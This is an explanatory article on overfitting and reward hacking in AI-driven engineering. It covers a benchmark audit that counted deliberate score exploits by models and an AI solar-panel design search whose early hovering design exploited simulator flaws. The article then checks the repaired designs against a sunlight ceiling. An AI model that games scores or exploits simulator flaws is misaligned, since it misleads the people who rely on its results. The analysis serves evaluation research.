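A design overfits when it works better on the cases used to develop it than on other cases of the kind it is meant for. One of the programs that Gemini 4 Argon wrote to reconstruct parts from drawings got a perfect score of 1 on each of two example parts. It scored only 0.14 and 0 on two similar hidden parts, because it missed details that the examples hadn't required. A program can overfit even if its developer was honestly trying to solve the problem.

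Cole and colleagues separately counted deliberate exploits, which they defined as attempts where the model's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering. They found 38 in 2,912 attempts, or 1.3 per cent. Eight had earned points, and they changed those scores to zero. This lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and did not change the models' ranking.

Removing every deliberate exploit that they found would therefore have done almost nothing to close the 18-point gap. But the low count may not apply elsewhere, because Cole and colleagues had AI agents try to exploit each task while building the benchmark, sometimes with access to the scoring code, and accepted only 26 of about 400 tasks that had passed automatic checks. The audit could also have missed some exploits, because language models did the first reading and people checked the exploits that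 the models reported.

Overfitting doesn't explain the whole gap either. In some tasks, the hidden cases are harder than the provided ones or differ from them by design, as with the aircraft's flights. In tasks where both sets of cases came from the same distribution, such as the concrete buildings, the average drop was 10.6 points.

Even a small drop can be misleading. On the concrete task, the raw drop for all 14 models was only 3.1 points. But when Cole and colleagues compared six of the models with the best known designs for the same buildings, the models' drop was 10.7 points larger. The hidden buildings may therefore have been easier to score well on, which would have concealed some overfitting. About half of the 10.7 points was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

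Hidden cases are less useful against a flaw in the simulator itself. If the flight simulator underestimated the drag on a certain wing shape, an aircraft with that wing would benefit on all 34 hidden flights. The limit of twelve test flights gives some protection, because a model has few chances to find such a flaw by trial and error. A search that can run the simulator thousands of times has many more chances, so its best designs need testing in a different simulator or in a real aircraft.

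## What the repaired solar search found and what it left untested

After the patches, Brenner's team ran new searches with the total panel area capped at 3, 5 or 20 times the area of the base. The table compares the resulting designs with a flat panel and with the open cube from the 2012 experiments. The energies are for 21 June in Boston, in milliwatt-hours (mW·h).

| Design | Panel area or cap (× base) | Peak power (mW) | Energy in the day (mW·h) | Compared with flat panel |
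|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 122.7 | 1012.3 | 1.00 |
| Candidate 85 | 3 | 168.5 | 1837.8 | 1.82 |
| High Table (Candidate 188) | 3 | 175.6 | 2011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube | 5 | 198.8 | 2265.3 | 2.24 |
| Cavity Fin (Candidate 60) | 5 | 209.6 | 2330.5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle | 20 | 205.9 | 2314.1 | 2.29 |

The best design, the Cavity Fin, collected 2.30 times as much energy as the flat panel, while the hovering design from the first search had scored about four times as much. Brenner and colleagues conclude that the constraints directed the search away from reward hacking and back to physically viable structures.

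### How much sunlight enters the box

Conservation of energy provides a check on these scores, because a design can't collect more light than enters the box around it. Seen from the sun, a box with a square base of width a and a height of h covers an area of

S = a² sin e + a · h · cos e · (|cos α| + |sin α|)

where e is the sun's angle above the horizon and α is its compass direction, measured from south. The first term is the top of the box and the second is the sides, which face the four compass points. For a cube in Boston at midsummer, S is 1.27a² at noon and 1.48a² at seven in the morning. The morning figure is more than four times the area that a flat panel presents to the sun at that hour.

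Multiplying S by the sunlight's strength and the 12 per cent cell efficiency, then summing over the day, gives a ceiling of about 2,620 mW·h for a cube with 35-millimetre sides. With reflection included, the same equations give 1,011 mW·h for a flat panel of that width, almost exactly the reported figure. The ceiling is about 2.6 times the flat panel's output, and all the final designs are below it.

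The hovering design scored well above this limit. If its panels stayed inside the box and the flat panel covered the same base, there wasn't enough sunlight for hovering alone to produce a fourfold gain. Light passing beneath the raised panels can account for only part of the score, so the rest must have come from another error, such as shadows that the ray tracer missed, or from panels outside the box. A rule rejecting any score above 2.6 flat panels would have caught this design even if nobody had noticed that it was floating.

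The paper gives two box heights. In the shorter box, which is half as high as it is wide, the ceiling is 1,910 mW·h. The High Table, the cube, the Cavity Fin and the waffle all exceed this, so their scores are possible only in the taller box.

A score below the ceiling can still be false. If the ray tracer left out the shadow between two stacked flat panels, they would score 2,025 mW·h, slightly more than the High Table. It therefore helps to check whether each shape could plausibly collect as much energy as the simulator calculates.

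### Why the shapes are plausible

A simple table with three times the base area in panels could have a horizontal deck resting on two upright walls, one facing east and the other west. By the simulator's equations, the deck would collect 1,011 mW·h and the outer faces of the walls another 865, for a total of 1,876. Light entering through the open ends could add at most about 320. The High Table's score of 2,011.8 is within this range, so it can be explained without an exploit.

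The open cube intercepts every ray that enters the box, either on its outer walls or inside. It falls about 355 mW·h short of the ceiling because some light reflects away. A different shape can therefore beat the cube only by losing less light to reflection. Since the simulator counts only one reflection, such a shape could beat it by at most about 13 per cent.

The Cavity Fin is a south-facing cavity with an off-centre partition inside. At noon on the summer solstice, the sun is so high that its light strikes a south wall at 71 degrees from the perpendicular, and 27 per cent of it reflects off. Over the day, the cube's south wall loses about 87 mW·h this way. If the cavity is open to the south, light that reflects off one panel can strike another. This effect could account for the Cavity Fin's 65 mW·h advantage over the cube.

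The Tilted Waffle is a grid of thin walls. The north-south walls are vertical, and the east-west walls lean 19 degrees towards the south. At noon on the solstice in Boston, the sun is 19 degrees from vertical, so the leaning walls are parallel to its rays and cast almost no shadow.

These explanations support the claim that the search returned to physically possible ways of collecting light, but they are much weaker evidence that the Cavity Fin is better than the cube.

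### A lead of 2.9 per cent

The Cavity Fin's lead over the cube is smaller than the simulator's known errors. Bernardi and colleagues write that differences of 5 to 15 per cent between simulation and experiment are not uncommon, even when the simulation includes the main physical effects. They attribute the 1 per cent agreement for their cube to errors that cancelled out.

An error that affects two designs equally doesn't change which one is better, so a lead of 2.9 per cent could still be real. But the Cavity Fin's advantage probably depends on reflection at glancing angles, where the simulator is less tested. The 2012 group checked the simulator against a single cell tilted at up to 60 degrees from the light, whereas the sun strikes the cube's south wall at 71 degrees or more all day. The group's outdoor test of the cube included such angles, but it measured only the combined output of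 all the walls.

The headline gain of 2.3 times also depends on the baseline, a simulated flat panel that produces 1.01 watt-hours. The real cell that Bernardi and colleagues measured on a June day produced 1.22 watt-hours. If a real Cavity Fin matched the simulator's prediction, it would produce 1.9 times as much energy as that cell.

The 2012 group had already found a lead of this size over the cube when they simulated a funnel-shaped design with features from their earlier genetic search. Over a year in Boston, the funnel produced 477.94 kilowatt-hours per square metre of base and the cube produced 464.40, also a lead of 2.9 per cent. The two leads aren't directly comparable, because the funnel's cells reflected less light and the simulation covered a whole year. But they suggest the cube was already close to the best possible shape, and the ceiling explains why.

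Brenner and colleagues suggest a limit for a different reason. The waffle collected slightly less energy than the Cavity Fin despite having four times the area allowance, which they interpret as a sign of a physical ceiling caused by panels shading one another. But the Cavity Fin also fits within the waffle's larger area cap, and its triangles could be split to make 50 panels without changing its shape. The best design under the larger cap must therefore be at least as good as the Cavity Fin. The waffle scored lower because the search failed to find that design, so its score is not evidence that extra area reduces what is possible.

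### Millimetres or metres

The paper describes a base 20 metres wide, but its reported energies and the Tilted Waffle's dimensions fit a model 35 millimetres wide. Brenner and colleagues report gaps of about 1.75 millimetres between the Waffle's walls and channels 20 times as deep as they are wide, which makes the channels about 35 millimetres deep. Scaled up to a base 20 metres wide, the channels would be about a metre across.

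The scale determines how strict a tolerance is. A rule requiring 2 millimetres between panels would reject the whole waffle in the small model but would hardly affect any normal design in the large one. The team's repairs targeted slivers less than a millimetre wide and closely stacked panels, so their effect depends on which scale the simulator used when it applied them.

Narrow channels also need closely spaced rays. In its searches, the 2012 group divided each triangle into 100 sub-cells. On a wall 35 millimetres square, made of two triangles, this puts the sample points about 2.5 millimetres apart, wider than one of the waffle's channels. When the sun is 45 degrees away from the direction of a wall, only the top 1.75 millimetres is lit, and the sample points could miss the lit strip completely or exaggerate its size. With the 10,000 sub-cells the group used for final results, the points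 would be 0.25 millimetres apart and about seven rows would fall in the strip.

Brenner and colleagues do not report re-scoring their designs on a finer grid. The waffle and the Cavity Fin differ by only 0.7 per cent, so a small sampling error could reverse their order. In Tang's search for bodies that fit through a corridor, more than half of the best method's gain disappeared under stricter checks.

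The simulator may also underestimate the waffle. When a ray hits a wall at 10 degrees to its surface, 43 per cent of the light reflects. If that light hits the opposite wall at the same angle, 19 per cent of the original light is left. The simulator counts only one reflection, so it discards this remainder, but in a deep channel most of it would hit more panels. Ignoring later reflections affects accuracy little in an open cube, where most light arrives at steeper angles.

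The waffle's reported dimensions are also hard to reconcile with its area cap. Dividing a 35-millimetre base into even channels 1.75 millimetres wide would take 21 parallel walls. If each wall were as large as the base, these walls alone would exceed the cap of 20 base areas, without counting the walls that cross them. Either the spacing is uneven, the walls are smaller or one of the published figures is wrong.

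### Tests missing from the study

The study doesn't include a run with only one constraint removed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Rerunning the final searches without the connectivity check, but with the repaired shadow test and the limits on position, would be especially useful because the hovering design's score was too high for hovering to explain. If the best score stayed close to 2.3 flat panels, most of the false energy would have come from other errors.

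No one has tested the final designs in a second simulator. Running the patched simulator on cases with known answers would take less work. Bernardi and colleagues tested their original code with a small mirror ten metres from a wall 50 metres high. The wall shaded the mirror until late morning, and after that the mirror should have reflected all its light onto the wall. The simulated power matched the expected values for both the shading and the reflection. But a test with ten metres between the surfaces couldn't reveal that the ray tracer missed shadows between panels less than a millimetre apart. A suitable new test would place one flat panel above another, reduce the gap in steps and check that their combined output never exceeded the limit set by the incoming sunlight.

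The study also has no load analysis, so a design that passes the connectivity check could still fall over. Scale matters here too, because a wind of 20 metres per second exerts a pressure of about 240 newtons per square metre. On a wall 20 metres square, the force is about 96,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-tonne lorry, but on a wall 35 millimetres square it is only 0.3 newtons.

Wind did affect an earlier design from the 2012 group, a solar charging tower for electric bicycles. They simulated several shapes about four metres tall with a base of roughly one square metre. The best would have produced 3,017 kilowatt-hours a year, but because of weather and wind they chose one that would produce 2,525. They gave up 16 per cent of the energy, more than five times the Cavity Fin's lead over the cube.

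Nobody has reported building any of the new designs. A tabletop model of the Cavity Fin would be a small project, since the 2012 group mounted commercial cells on 3D-printed plastic frames. But MIT News reported at the time that the more complicated shapes with the biggest advantage in the simulations, such as a cube with every face dimpled inwards, would be difficult to manufacture.

A prototype would also show how much material the designs need. The simulated cube counts as five base areas because each panel collects light on both sides. The real cube needed nine cells, with separate ones on the inside and outside of each wall. Brenner and colleagues say the High Table recovers nearly 89 per cent of the cube's energy with 40 per cent less material, but the 40 per cent is based on simulated panels, so the saving in cells could differ, depending on how many panels need cells on both sides.

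### One clear day in June

Some of the designs' likely weaknesses come from the objective, not from reward hacking. The team chose to maximise the energy from direct sunlight on a single day. A design that really does this isn't exploiting a flaw, even if it would be a poor choice for someone who wanted electricity all year.

The waffle's tilt shows how closely a search can fit its objective. Its leaning walls are parallel to the sun's rays at noon on the June solstice, but in Boston the noon sun is 42 degrees from the vertical at the equinoxes and 66 degrees in late December. At noon on an equinox, the rays would hit only about the top four millimetres of each leaning wall. The waffle would still intercept the light that enters its box, but most of its panel area would be dark.

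Testing on a single day can understate the advantage of three-dimensional designs. Bernardi and colleagues calculated that an open cube in Boston would collect 2.81 times as much energy as a flat panel over a whole year, compared with the 2.24 times that Brenner's team reports for the solstice. The advantage grows in winter because the sun stays low. For a 50-metre building, Bernardi and colleagues found that covering the walls as well as the roof would collect about 6 times as much energy as covering the roof alone in June, and 20 times as much in January. Optimising for annual energy could therefore increase the gains over a flat panel and change which shape performs best.

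Scattered light could also change the ranking. The simulator adds 10 per cent to direct sunlight as a rough allowance for light scattered by the air, but this extra light comes from the sun's direction rather than from the whole sky. In the 2012 experiments, clouds increased the three-dimensional structures' advantage over a flat panel. But an opening or tilt that suits direct sunlight may be less useful under a bright, cloudy sky.

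The simulator leaves out electrical losses, which matter more in designs with many shaded panels. In a real array, shaded cells can draw current from lit ones. The 2012 group showed this by wiring four cells in parallel and covering some of them with black tape, which reduced the output of the whole array. Adding a diode to each cell almost eliminated the loss but lowered the voltage slightly. The waffle has 50 panels in deep, narrow channels, so it would need far more of this wiring than a cube.

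### The 500-triangle fan

The paper's largest final design has 50 panels, so the 500-triangle fan in Google's announcement remains unexplained. Dorfman and Brenner wrote on 19 May 2026, days after the paper appeared, that the fan has "zero backward shading", but they gave no yield or area for it. They also didn't mention the exploits or patches, so it is unclear whether the fan came from a repaired search.

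The public code doesn't settle the question. Google Research has released the general tree search with a few example tasks, none of which involves solar panels. A copy published by another user, Achuan-2, has a longer guide that points to applications from eight papers in public health, climate, hydrology, economics and combinatorics but doesn't mention the solar study. As of early December 2026, no later version of the solar paper or independent replication of its results appears to have been published.
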